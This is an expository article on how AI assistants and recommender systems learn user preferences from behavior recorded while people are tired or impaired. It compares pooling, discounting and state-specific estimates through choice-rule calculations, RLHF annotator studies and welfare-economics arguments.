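# Learning user preferences from behavior recorded while users are fatigued or impaired

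## How assistants learn preferences, and why the user's state matters

Preference learning means estimating what a person wants from choices, ratings, clicks, messages or other behavior. Recommender systems, which rank products or films for each customer, are perhaps its best-known use, according to *Advances in Machine Learning for the Behavioral Sciences* (2019), and AI assistants now rely on it too. Some of the behavior these systems learn from occurs while people are tired, short of sleep, stressed, hungry, in pain or drunk. A pizza order from eleven at night goes into the same log as a salad order from noon. How much the pizza order should count depends partly on how such conditions affect people. Most of the evidence on this comes from psychology and economics, and there are few direct tests on AI assistants.

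### What the systems learn from

The simplest record of a preference is an explicit rating, such as a score from one to five or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Clicks and purchases are also records, and they require no extra effort from the user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) adds how long a page stays open, whether the user closes a tab, and whether the user repeats a question to a chatbot. These signals need interpreting, because a repeated question may mean that the first answer was bad or that a sleepy user forgot having asked.

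Some recommender systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is generally engagement, such as a click. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that each click then reflects the user's valuation at that moment, given their beliefs and emotions at the time, and that the system simply adds up the clicks.

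Chatbots learn preferences largely from comparisons, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Some developers offer a scale of five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that they still reduce the result to a win or a loss before training. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a program that predicts, as a single number, how much people would like an answer. It is often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a score, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The chatbot then trains to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. Most of the people making the comparisons are paid annotators. If their tiredness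 matters, it affects everyone who uses the chatbot, whereas a user's own late-night orders mainly affect that user.

Assistants also store facts from conversations. ChatGPT's first memory feature, in April 2024, saved a detail when the user gave a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that builds a picture of the user from past chats, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* announces a more capable version. The process also picks up implicit preferences, so ChatGPT can use a remark about living near San Francisco to suggest places nearby. In an example from OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, a user who once mentioned liking Thai food later asks what to have for lunch, and ChatGPT may take the old remark into account. Users can correct or delete what it has stored. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI may also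 train its models on chats and memories from personal accounts when the user has the relevant setting on.

Unlike a log of orders, a stored sentence such as "Likes pizza" does not record how many orders it is based on or what time the user placed them.

### The choice rule

To get from choices back to wants, a system needs an assumption about how wants produce choices. The standard one is:

p(A over B) = σ(β·Δu)

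Here p(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A over B. Δu is how much more the person wants A than B, and it is negative when they want B more. β is the person's consistency, a positive number that measures how closely their choices follow their wants. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With β = 1, the probability of picking A is 50% when Δu is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3. As β falls toward zero, the person picks almost at random, and as β grows, they nearly always pick the option they want more.

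Economists and psychologists call this the Luce-Shepard choice rule, and in chatbot training it is usually called the Bradley-Terry model. To learn preferences, a system applies the rule in reverse, estimating β·Δu from recorded choices. If a user picked A in 73 orders out of 100, the value of β·Δu that makes this record most probable is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Training a reward model applies the same method to thousands of answers at once, adjusting their scores until the recorded verdicts are as probable as possible.

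The choices in this calculation reveal only the product β·Δu. Doubling the strength of every want has the same effect on the choices as doubling β, the user's consistency, which is why Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, mostly leave β out and work with wants alone. Leaving it out is harmless as long as β is the same for every choice in the record. If β drops at night, a system that holds it at 1 will mistake the user's carelessness for weaker wants. Some researchers give each annotator a separate β, but Liu and colleagues observe that this is typically one number for all contexts, and that only some recent models let it vary with the type of prompt.

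The usual method also assumes one fixed Δu. Carroll and colleagues describe existing alignment techniques as fitting a single, static reward function to people whose preferences change. One exception is *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), which models a driver with one reward function for calm driving, another for rushed driving, and the probabilities of switching between them.

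Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, let the score of each answer depend on the annotator's state instead of assuming a fixed Δu. Each state then has its own Δu and choice probability, and the training data mix these probabilities in proportion to how often each state occurred. More data will average out states that push judgments in random directions around a stable value, but it won't correct for a common state that always pushes the same way. In one hypothetical example, a fifth of the annotations come from a state that raises the chance of preferring a certain answer by 15 percentage points. An even split between two answers becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted reward difference moves from 0 to about 0.12, however many labels the developer buys. They present the mechanism as a hypothesis, without direct evidence that it has affected any chatbot.

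The available evidence on annotators is indirect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, along with culture, expertise and interface design, as a source of variation in human judgments, but gives no effect sizes. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, which the paper treats as a symptom of fatigue. However, only two of the three annotators showed a consistent trend, and boredom would also lengthen the runs.

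Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied annotator inconsistency from any cause. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency shifts ratings in a particular direction and doesn't simply average out. This is evidence against treating all unreliable answers as random error, although inconsistent annotators may also hold different views from the rest, and tiredness is only one of many possible causes of inconsistency.

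### States, hot and cold

A state is a person's temporary condition when they act, such as being rested, tired, stressed, hungry or drunk. An impaired state is one that measurably weakens attention, memory, self-control or judgment. Calling a state impaired does not settle whether choices made in it should count for less.

Much of the vocabulary for such states comes from the economist George Loewenstein. *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) attributes behavior that people know is against their own interest to visceral factors, which are bodily drives and strong feelings, such as hunger, pain, craving or fatigue, that change how attractive options seem at the moment. Visceral factors come and go with circumstances, while tastes change slowly through experience and reflection. A person under the influence of a visceral factor is in a hot state, and a person free of it is in a cold one, though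 Loewenstein thought of heat as a matter of degree. Someone slightly sleepy may sensibly skip an evening out, someone sleepier stays in bed past the alarm and regrets it, and at the extreme people fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to. He also expected the influence to be quite specific, so that a hungry person grows impatient for food but probably not for money. He held that people in a cold state underestimate these effects, an error now known as the empathy gap. Loewenstein called his claims propositions to mark them as tentative, and he supported them with earlier experiments, clinical reports and everyday examples.

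Fatigue, sleep loss, stress and intoxication should be distinguished, since the literature often conflates them. Fatigue builds up with effort and time on a task, and a break may relieve it. Sleep loss comes from short nights or long hours awake, and can affect a person before they have done any work that day. Coffee can mask it, but only sleep ends it. Stress is a response to threat, or to demands a person struggles to meet, and it may leave the person wide awake. Intoxication comes from a substance, depends on the dose, and fades as the body clears the substance.

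All four may well occur together at midnight on a Friday. But an experiment that keeps volunteers up all night provides evidence about sleep loss, and applying its results to someone who is tired after a long afternoon takes further argument. The four also don't fit the hot and cold scheme equally well. Sleepiness is a drive toward sleep, much as hunger is a drive toward food. Craving a drink is also a drive, but being drunk isn't a drive toward anything in particular.

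### Salad or pizza

Suppose a user, Ana, orders dinner through an assistant and always chooses between salad and pizza. She places 60% of her orders when rested and 40% when tired, where "tired" means worn out after a working day, with normal sleep and no alcohol. When rested, she wants salad more, with a Δu of +1. When tired, she wants pizza more, and by a wider margin, so her Δu for salad is −2. Her consistency, β, is 1 in both states. Another user, Ben, has the same split of rested and tired orders, but his Δu for salad is always +1, and his β falls from 1 to 0.25 when he is tired.

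| User | State | Δu for salad | β | Share of salad orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Rested | +1 | 1 | 73% |
| Ana | Tired | −2 | 1 | 12% |
| Ben | Rested | +1 | 1 | 73% |
| Ben | Tired | +1 | 0.25 | 56% |

Ana shows a preference shift, a systematic change between states in which option a person favors. Ben shows choice noise, random error that makes a person's choices less consistent without changing what they want. Under the choice rule, noise moves the share of salad orders toward 50% but never past it, because β stays positive, so no amount of added noise could turn Ben's 73% into Ana's 12%. A weaker preference, however, can produce the same orders as noise. If Ben's liking for salad had shrunk to +0.25 and his consistency had not changed, he would also order salad 56% of the time. The example specifies that Ben's change is noise, but an observer could not tell this from his orders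 alone.

In 100 orders, Ana's log contains about 49 salads and 51 pizzas, so an assistant that pooled her orders would treat her as indifferent between the two. Ben's log contains about 66 salads and 34 pizzas.

The assistant has to choose which record to act on for each decision. In principle this is simple for Ben, who wants salad and whose tired orders reflect that preference with more error. For Ana, knowing both values of Δu exactly would not settle the choice. When she opens the app at nine on a weekday evening, either salad or pizza has to come first on the screen. On Sunday morning, well rested, she asks the assistant to plan the week's dinners, most of which she will eat tired. And if the assistant keeps a one-line note on her tastes for later conversations, it has to decide what to write.

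Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem. A user named Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food, then later tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. Alice's assistant at least has an explicit instruction from her, while Ana's has only her food orders.

The assistant could treat the orders Ana places while tired in five main ways. It could count them the same as her other orders, since every order is a real choice by the same person. It could give them less weight, as a poorer guide to what she wants. It could estimate how tiredness affects her choices and correct for it, so that these orders also help show what she wants apart from the tiredness. It could keep separate estimates of what she wants when rested and when tired, and use each only when she is in that state. Or it could let Ana decide which orders should count,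 and learn from those.

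## The case for counting all behavior equally

Pooling means fitting one set of preferences to all of a user's behavior, with equal weight whether the user was rested, fatigued or impaired. A system pools by default when its logs don't record the user's state, and most logs don't. Pooling can also be defended as a deliberate choice.

The argument starts from revealed preference, the principle that choices show what a person prefers. When Ana orders a pizza, she gives up money and the chance to have a salad instead, which is more than she gives up by saying in a survey that she would like to eat better. An assistant that overrides the order needs better evidence of what she wants, and such evidence is hard to find. Her tiredness doesn't obviously disqualify the order either, since she is tired on many evenings and still has to eat.

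Pooling also avoids having to sort sound choices from unsound ones. A designer who discards tired pizza orders but keeps tired salad orders is applying a view about diet. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) describe the general dilemma. Leaving people's choices alone respects revealed preference but does little about mistakes, while nudging people toward better choices requires assumptions about what is good for everybody. They believe AI can offer a way out, so they do not defend pooling, but they describe its main attraction fairly.

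The rest of the argument is statistical. Tired people make mistakes in both directions, so over enough orders the mistakes should cancel out. How well this holds depends on how tiredness affects the person, and it differs between Ana and Ben.

### What pooling does to Ana and Ben

Ana places 60% of her orders when rested and 40% when tired, so her overall salad rate is 0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.486. If β is held at 1, the single Δu that best fits this rate is ln(0.486/0.514), or about −0.06. This value implies that she is close to indifferent, but she isn't in either state.

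Pooling averages how often she picks each dish and then converts the result into a want, which gives −0.05. Averaging her two wants directly would give 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2. Her rate of picking pizza can't rise above 100% however badly she wants it, so a very strong want counts for less in pooling than in an average of wants.

The same calculation for other mixes of rested and tired orders gives these results:

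| Orders placed tired | Ana's salad share | Ana's estimated Δu | Ben's salad share | Ben's estimated Δu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | +1.00 | 73% | +1.00 |
| 40% | 49% | −0.05 | 66% | +0.68 |
| 80% | 24% | −1.14 | 60% | +0.39 |
| 100% | 12% | −2.00 | 56% | +0.25 |

The estimate for Ana ranges from +1 to −2 depending on when she opens the app, and it changes sign when about 38% of her orders are placed while she is tired. A busy month at work, or a company that sends her discount codes at ten at night, could therefore move pizza to the top of her screen without any change in what she wants in either state.

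A defender of pooling all behavior can accept that a busy month changes the estimate of Ana's preferences. If she spends more evenings tired, she will want pizza more often, and the estimate should reflect that. But this defense works only if Ana is tired about as often when the assistant acts as she was when it learned from her. If she cooks when she is rested and orders in when she is tired, her log contains too many tired evenings to be a good guide to what she would like on vacation.

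The estimate of Ben's preference correctly favors salad at every mix, but too weakly. This is harmless if the assistant only has to decide which dish to list first, but it matters when the assistant weighs that preference against something else. Suppose a discount on pizza is worth 0.8 to Ben on the same scale. He would still prefer the salad by 0.2, but an assistant that estimates his preference for salad at 0.68 would get him the pizza.

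An assistant that always lists pizza first would match about 51 of Ana's 100 orders, and one that switched to salad whenever she was rested would match about 79. Knowing Ben's state wouldn't change his list, because salad comes first whether or not he is rested. Listing salad first matches 66 of his orders.

With more than two dishes on the menu, the way pooling ranks them partly redeems it for someone like Ana. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens when developers fit one reward model to conflicting judgments. Given unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in setting the scores, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. This is because each option's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate at the best fit, and a higher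 score always means a higher predicted rate. The survey is about people who disagree with one another, but *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) states the same theorem for any hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice and that the system doesn't observe. A user's tiredness fits that description.

Suppose the menu also has soup, which Ana likes almost as much as her favorite in both states, 0.2 less than salad when rested and 0.2 less than pizza when tired. With her usual mix of orders, soup beats a random rival about 60% of the time, compared with 46% for pizza and 44% for salad, so the pooled estimate ranks soup first. Soup is never Ana's first choice, but it is a sensible guess for an assistant that can't tell how tired she is. This is probably the best argument for pooling preferences that really conflict. The classic criticism, which Halpern and colleagues also make,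 is that the rule favors bland options over ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

### Which errors average out

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the general form of the calculation, for annotators who compare chatbot answers. Let p₀ be the probability that an annotator in a normal state prefers answer A to answer B. Let f be the share of labels that come from some other state, and let δ be the change in probability which that state causes. A developer who collects the labels without recording the state sees a mixed rate:

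p(mixed) = (1 − f)·p₀ + f·(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + f·δ

A reward model trained on the labels fits this mixed rate. For Ana, p₀ is 0.731, f is 0.4 and δ is −0.612, so the mixed rate is again 0.486.

More labels bring the measured rate closer to the mixed rate, but they can't bring the mixed rate closer to p₀, because the number of labels doesn't appear in the formula. They shrink only effects that are independent across people and occasions and that average out to zero.

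By this test, even Ben's errors don't average out completely. His salad rate falls from 73% to 56% whenever he is tired, so his δ is always −0.17. A million orders from him would give the same estimate of +0.68 as a hundred, only more precisely. Defenders of pooling can still argue that this kind of noise never reverses a preference, but that is a weaker claim than that slips cancel out.

Annotators may also tire together, since many share a vendor, a schedule and a workload. Tiring together leaves f·δ unchanged but makes the measured rate less reliable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, supply about as much information as 48 independent ones. They chose the inputs for illustration and know of no direct measurement of the correlation.

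Their paper does not measure the effect but proposes an audit for one form of it, in which annotators under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The audit would give a chatbot 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some plainly factual, and check whether such validation appears mainly in answers to the distressing ones. They acknowledge that a positive result would not show that the annotators' states were the cause. Researchers would need records of individual annotators over time, or controlled experiments, to show that. Most of the public evidence of strain also comes from content moderators, who look at violent and abusive material, and much less comes from annotators who compare answers.

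There is firmer evidence on how random errors in the data affect what a model learns. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public set of comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. With 30% of the labels reversed, the smaller of two models still ranked more than 61% of test pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model, and about 33% for the larger one. As in Ben's case, but on a larger scale, the errors weakened the preferences a model learned more than they changed their direction. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similar tolerance. Its reward model scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark when a quarter of the labels were random, close to its score without noise, and 0.757 when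 half were.

The tolerance depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart, the reward signal almost disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the clearest difference left it largely intact. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), which made the chance of a reversal depend on the item, reports that accuracy fell sharply for all the existing methods it compared as reversals became more common. Tired annotators presumably make more mistakes on pairs that are hard to tell apart. But someone who guesses between two answers is right half the time, so their labels should do less damage than Wu's reversals.

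*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* examines the errors of real annotators over a long job. Three native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. As their runs of identical labels grew longer, their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

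Fatigue is only one possible explanation for the lower agreement, and nobody measured how tired the annotators were. How fast they worked made no difference to agreement. The best predictor was the time between the first and last person's label for the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three people labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. The later batches ran into assignment deadlines and the end of the semester, and the student annotators spread them over more days.

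About 97% of the tweets received a positive, negative or neutral label by majority or unanimous vote, and training on these pooled labels still raised the scores of three language models by 29 to 43 points out of 100. This is mildly encouraging for pooling, but a majority vote only removes errors that differ from one annotator to the next. By far the most common disagreement was between negative and neutral, and a count of disagreements can't show whether the later labels leaned toward one of the two.

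### Choices made in a hurry

An older study comes closer to testing what a system learns from impaired choices, although the impairment was haste. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked people online to pick four movies from a set of 42. Each movie came with a stranger's recommendation, under a randomly assigned name that suggested the stranger's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while the others had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes.

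In the first experiment, with 981 participants, unhurried people were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a movie when the name suggested someone from their own group. Hurried people were 3.1 points more likely to do so. The researchers then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank movies for the same set of other participants. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, while the other ranked them about one place higher.

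The second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. The preference for own-group names was 0.8 points among the unhurried and 0.5 among the hurried, and neither figure was statistically significant. Yet the algorithms ranked own-group recommendations higher, by 1.9 places after training on unhurried choices and 3.3 after training on hurried ones. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which makes a faint tendency easier to detect, and that ranking can turn a small difference in click rates into a larger difference in position. Small errors in behavior may therefore not stay small in what the system learns.

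Still, haste did not visibly increase the bias of the choices in that experiment, so the claim that haste increases bias rests on the first one. Agan (2025) registered a plan for a larger version with 1,600 white men, also under the title *Automating Automaticity*. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of 2.1 points between hurried and unhurried people, which is more than the 1.7 points in the first experiment. The registration lists no results.

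The 2023 paper also includes audits of Facebook. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens while researchers recorded the first 60 posts in their News Feed, and the users rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person. Among posts with the same rating, News Feed placed those from people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. The researchers checked People You May Know, the feature that suggests new friends, for 436 users and found no such gap. They also audited 200 users in India, defining groups by religion, and found a gap of 1.11 places in News Feed but detected none in the friend suggestions.

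A separate survey found that people put more thought into choosing friends than into reacting to posts, which would explain the pattern. But Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two algorithms differ in other ways too, and they could not see how either one worked internally.

Haste is an imperfect stand-in for impairment, because a tired user at home can take their time over a menu and a person racing a countdown may be wide awake. Agan and colleagues expect stress, or anything else that uses up attention, to work much as haste does, and some participants called the countdown stressful. But the researchers tested nobody who was drunk or short of sleep. They also studied a bias that many people would disown on reflection, unlike a desire for pizza. The effect of training does carry over. If a condition pushes choices in a consistent direction, an algorithm trained on those choices can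 reproduce the push and even enlarge it. Experiments on people are needed to determine whether fatigue is such a condition.

### What filtering would cost

Even if pooling distorts what a system learns, the developer shouldn't necessarily leave out impaired behavior. For Ana, discarding the tired orders would give an estimate of +1, and the assistant would then list salad first on evenings when she picks pizza 88% of the time.

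Filtering also discards data. Removing the orders Ben placed while tired would center the estimate of his preference on the correct +1, but it would leave only 60 of every 100 orders to estimate from. When the record is short, the lost precision adds more error than the bias would. By the usual large-sample approximation, pooling all the orders has the smaller expected squared error until Ben has placed about 39 orders, and filtering does better after that. This assumes the filter identifies every tired order correctly.

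Actual filters are much less accurate. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes filters that use a reward model to decide which human preference labels to keep and which to reverse. People who checked the single-model filters agreed with 69% to 72% of their decisions to keep a label, but only 57% to 61% of their decisions to reverse one. A filter that combined two models did better, and the paper concludes that this filtering reduced systematic errors overall. So a filter can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. However, these filters judged labels by the answers being compared, while a filter for tiredness would have to infer the annotator's state, which is probably harder.

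A developer could instead remove inconsistent annotators, whatever the cause. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this improves a reward model. They also found no easy way to screen for such annotators, because demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. In one of their two datasets, the median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale for more than half of the pairs of similar items they rated, so a strict filter would remove a large share of annotators.

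Some errors in the learned scores also do no harm, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* for a simplified model of chatbot training with a single prompt. A wrong score has almost no effect if the chatbot hardly ever gives that answer. A wrong score is also usually harmless if it is below the average score of the chatbot's answers at the start of training, unless the answer is really the best one available. An error can even help, because training can stall for a long time on a mediocre answer that the chatbot gives often, and a score that is too low steers the chatbot away from that answer.

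Other errors grow during training. In the idealized case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyze, an error of Δr in the difference between two answers' scores multiplies the odds of the chatbot giving one answer over the other by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from earlier behavior. Their hypothetical error of 0.12 would raise the odds by 13% if λ were 1 and more than triple them if λ were 0.1. A developer therefore can't tell from the labels alone whether the errors from pooling will matter, because their effect also depends on the chatbot's answers before training and the strength of the penalty.

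## The case for discounting choices made in impaired states

American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of traffic because they looked left, even though they know cars come from the right. Nobody would conclude from this that they wanted to be hit. According to the discounting view, some of what people do while tired or drunk is similarly poor evidence of what serves them, so a system that learns from behavior should give those actions less weight or ignore them.

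The assistant can discount a choice without refusing to carry it out. For example, it can order Ana's pizza immediately and still leave that choice out when it estimates what she likes.

### Ranking options when choices conflict

The most careful version of the view comes from welfare economics. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) consider a planner who, much like an assistant, decides on someone's behalf and wants to be guided by that person's own choices, even though the choices conflict.

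They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options open to the person. The ancillary condition, d, is anything about the circumstances that may affect the choice but that the planner doesn't count as part of what the person gets, such as the order of a list or the moment of choosing. The planner then decides which situations to take guidance from, and these make up the welfare-relevant domain. Within it, Bernheim and Rangel define the unambiguous choice relation, P*:

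x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

If the person sometimes chooses x over y and sometimes y over x, P* ranks neither above the other, and the planner must accept the ambiguity. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* has no cycles, so any finite menu has at least one option that no other option ranks above. They also prove that P* never contradicts a choice within the domain, and that no other relation with this property ranks more pairs of options.

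A partial ranking can still be useful. In an example from Bernheim (2016), a man has two football tickets, and the least he would accept for them varies with the circumstances but is always between $50 and $60. The planner can conclude that going to the game is worth at least $50 and at most $60 to him.

Suppose Ana always orders salad when rested and pizza when tired. P* does not rank the two dishes when the domain includes all her orders, but it ranks salad above pizza once the planner removes the tired orders.

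In the earlier example, Ana's choices are less consistent. She orders pizza 27% of the time even when rested, and a single one of those orders prevents salad from ranking above pizza, because P* requires that she never choose pizza over salad. An assistant working from real orders would need a looser rule, such as ranking salad above pizza if the user wants salad more in every state in the domain. Under this rule, Ana's two dishes stay unranked until the assistant excludes her tired orders. Ben's salad ranks above pizza even with all his orders included, because he wants salad more in both states.

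The looser rule also limits the cases in which the assistant must choose between Ana's rested and tired preferences. Her Δu for salad is +1 when rested and −2 when tired, so the assistant doesn't have to choose if a the better meal is the same in both states. That would be pizza if a discount on it were worth more than 1 to her in either state, or salad if a discount on it were worth more than 2.

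All this assumes that tiredness is an ancillary condition, and often it isn't. In a footnote, Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of what the person gets, so the same meal counts as a different outcome when the person is hungry than when they are full. They do this because some conditions stay the same when a planner takes over the decision. Ana will be just as tired at dinner whoever orders it. On this reading, her orders don't conflict, because she prefers pizza on tired evenings and salad on rested ones.

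Ana's order can conflict with what she wants at the meal when she chooses in one state and eats in another. Bernheim's 2016 paper describes a man ordering lunch for a meeting a week away. His choice between a sandwich and a salad may depend on whether he orders at one o'clock, just after eating, or at four, when he is hungry. His hunger at four has no bearing on how hungry he will be at the meeting. The case for removing Ana's tired orders is therefore strongest when the assistant is planning meals she will eat rested, and weakest when she wants dinner in half an hour.

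### Grounds for removing a choice

Removing situations from the domain can add rankings but never takes any away, so a planner who dislikes ambiguity will be tempted to remove many. Bernheim and Rangel want the planner to have independent evidence before removing any. Their main ground for removal is that the person misperceived the options, perhaps by attending to only a few of them, forgetting relevant facts or misjudging the consequences. Suppose someone picks x after hearing the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or a brain scan shows damage to their visual processing, the planner should go by the choice of x. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation that conflicts with choices made in sound ones.

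Hard evidence of this sort is often missing. Where reasonable people would agree that a situation is bad for clear thinking, Bernheim and Rangel would provisionally label it suspect and leave out the choices made in it. Anyone who disagrees could then check whether the conclusions still hold with those choices included.

They also discuss other grounds for discounting choices, with reservations. A planner could follow the person's usual choice and ignore the exceptions, which is close to what pooling does. But there is no neutral way to count situations, and the person may see the options most clearly in a rare one. A planner could instead keep the choices that form a coherent pattern and drop the anomalies, but any single choice is coherent by itself. Coherence also wouldn't help with Ana, since her tired orders are more consistent than her rested ones. Choices between two options may be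 more reliable than choices from a long menu, but rankings built only from such pairs can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

Addiction is Bernheim and Rangel's clearest case for excluding some choices when inferring a person's preferences. Their model in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004) assumes that addicts' drug use is frequently a mistake, that experience makes them sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and that they understand this weakness and try to manage it. The evidence for a mistake comes from neuroscience. One brain system learns which cues predict rewards, and addictive substances make it malfunction, so that it overestimates the coming reward when it encounters cues linked to past use. Bernheim and Rangel therefore exclude choices made in the presence of such cues and rely on choices made away from them, such as a commitment made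 in advance.

The argument works because it identifies a faulty mechanism and the circumstances that trigger it. Bernheim later stressed that the argument is narrow. It doesn't show that people are mistaken whenever they give in to something they had planned to resist. The same argument would justify removing the orders Ana placed while tired only with comparable evidence about tiredness.

### The tired person who understands the menu

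In the 2016 paper, Bernheim gave up some of his earlier positions and set out a stricter test. Under this test, a choice is a mistake if the person's understanding of the options or their consequences conflicted with information the person had, and the person would have chosen another of the available options in a setting without the misunderstanding.

In his example, a woman named Norma looks into two boxes and later has to pick one. The red box holds apples and the yellow one holds pears, but she misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas and picks it. She has misunderstood her options, but she has picked the wrong box only if she likes apples better than pears.

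Regret alone doesn't meet the test. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had picked the red one, she may have changed her mind, and Bernheim sees no reason to trust the later view over the earlier one. But if she says she forgot that the box held pears, she has identified the error.

Some of Ana's late orders would probably fail this test. She might tap the first pizza on the screen without noticing that the restaurant also sells salads, or forget that there is a cooked dinner in the fridge. But if she reads the whole menu, knows both dishes well, correctly expects to feel sluggish the next morning, and still orders the pizza, Bernheim's test gives no reason to remove that order. He thinks people may form their judgments anew each time they choose, giving some considerations more weight in one context than in another. Ana may well care more about comfort at nine in the evening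 and more about health at noon. If both judgments are well informed, Bernheim defers to both and leaves open which dish is better for her.

The test therefore applies to each order separately. Ana's tiredness is at most a reason to suspect that she misunderstood something. This position is much weaker than what many people mean when they say that late-night choices shouldn't count, and I think it is easier to defend.

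It is also easier to defend, because it doesn't require anyone to decide how much a person ought to care about health.

This approach requires evidence of what the person believed, which an order history doesn't contain. Bernheim suggests gathering it through factual questions, tests of understanding, and research on attention and memory. He gives the example of an experiment on financial education that he ran with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi. One investment grows $10 at 6% a day, compounded for 15 days. Another pays $24 after 15 days, almost exactly the same amount. Someone who would pay different prices for the two and fails a test on compound interest has probably misjudged the first. Researchers could offer such pairs to tired and rested people. If the two prices differed more among the tired people, that would suggest that tiredness causes misunderstanding, whether or not it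 also changes their tastes.

A defender of discounting may feel that this leaves out the most familiar failure, in which Ana knows she would rather have the salad but orders the pizza anyway. Bernheim and Rangel partly allowed for this in 2008 by mentioning impairments that stop people from carrying out what they want to do. Such impairments are hard to establish, though. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma drinks wine at a party and says she wishes she could get herself to drink less. He takes this to mean that she would choose soda if she could commit herself beforehand. That shows that two of her choices conflict, but not which of them was wrong.

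### Counting tired orders for less

An assistant doesn't have to choose between keeping an order and discarding it. It can count each tired order as a fraction of an order. With a weight of 0.25, Ana's 40 tired orders count as 10, so her weighted salad share is

(60 × 0.731 + 10 × 0.119) / 70 = 0.644

and the estimated Δu is ln(0.644/0.356), or +0.59. With equal weights it was −0.05. The table gives the estimates for other weights.

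| Weight on tired orders | Ana's estimated Δu | Ben's estimated Δu |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | +0.68 |
| 0.5 | +0.31 | +0.79 |
| 0.25 | +0.59 | +0.88 |
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

When the record is long, the lower weight moves Ben's estimate to +0.88, closer to the correct +1. The assistant then no longer gets him the pizza if a discount on it is worth 0.8 to him.

Ana's result is harder to defend. Like −0.05, the estimate of +0.59 doesn't describe her in either state, and it puts salad first on her tired evenings, as discarding those orders would. The order of the list also depends on a weight that can't be determined from her history. Salad comes first at any weight below about 0.91, so two designers who chose 0.90 and 0.95 would show her lists in opposite orders.

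Giving all tired orders the same weight shrinks the sound ones along with the mistaken ones and leaves the proportion between them unchanged. A weight of 0.25 therefore doesn't correct for the mistakes, even if three in four tired orders are mistaken. To do better, the assistant would have to identify the mistaken orders, and then it could drop them.

### Parallels in the law

The law lets people out of some contracts they made while impaired. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law, a drunk person can void a contract only if they were unable to understand it reasonably, or to act reasonably in relation to it, and the other party had reason to know this. They must also repudiate it promptly after sobering up. The condition about acting reasonably goes further than Bernheim's test, since it can cover someone who understood the terms.

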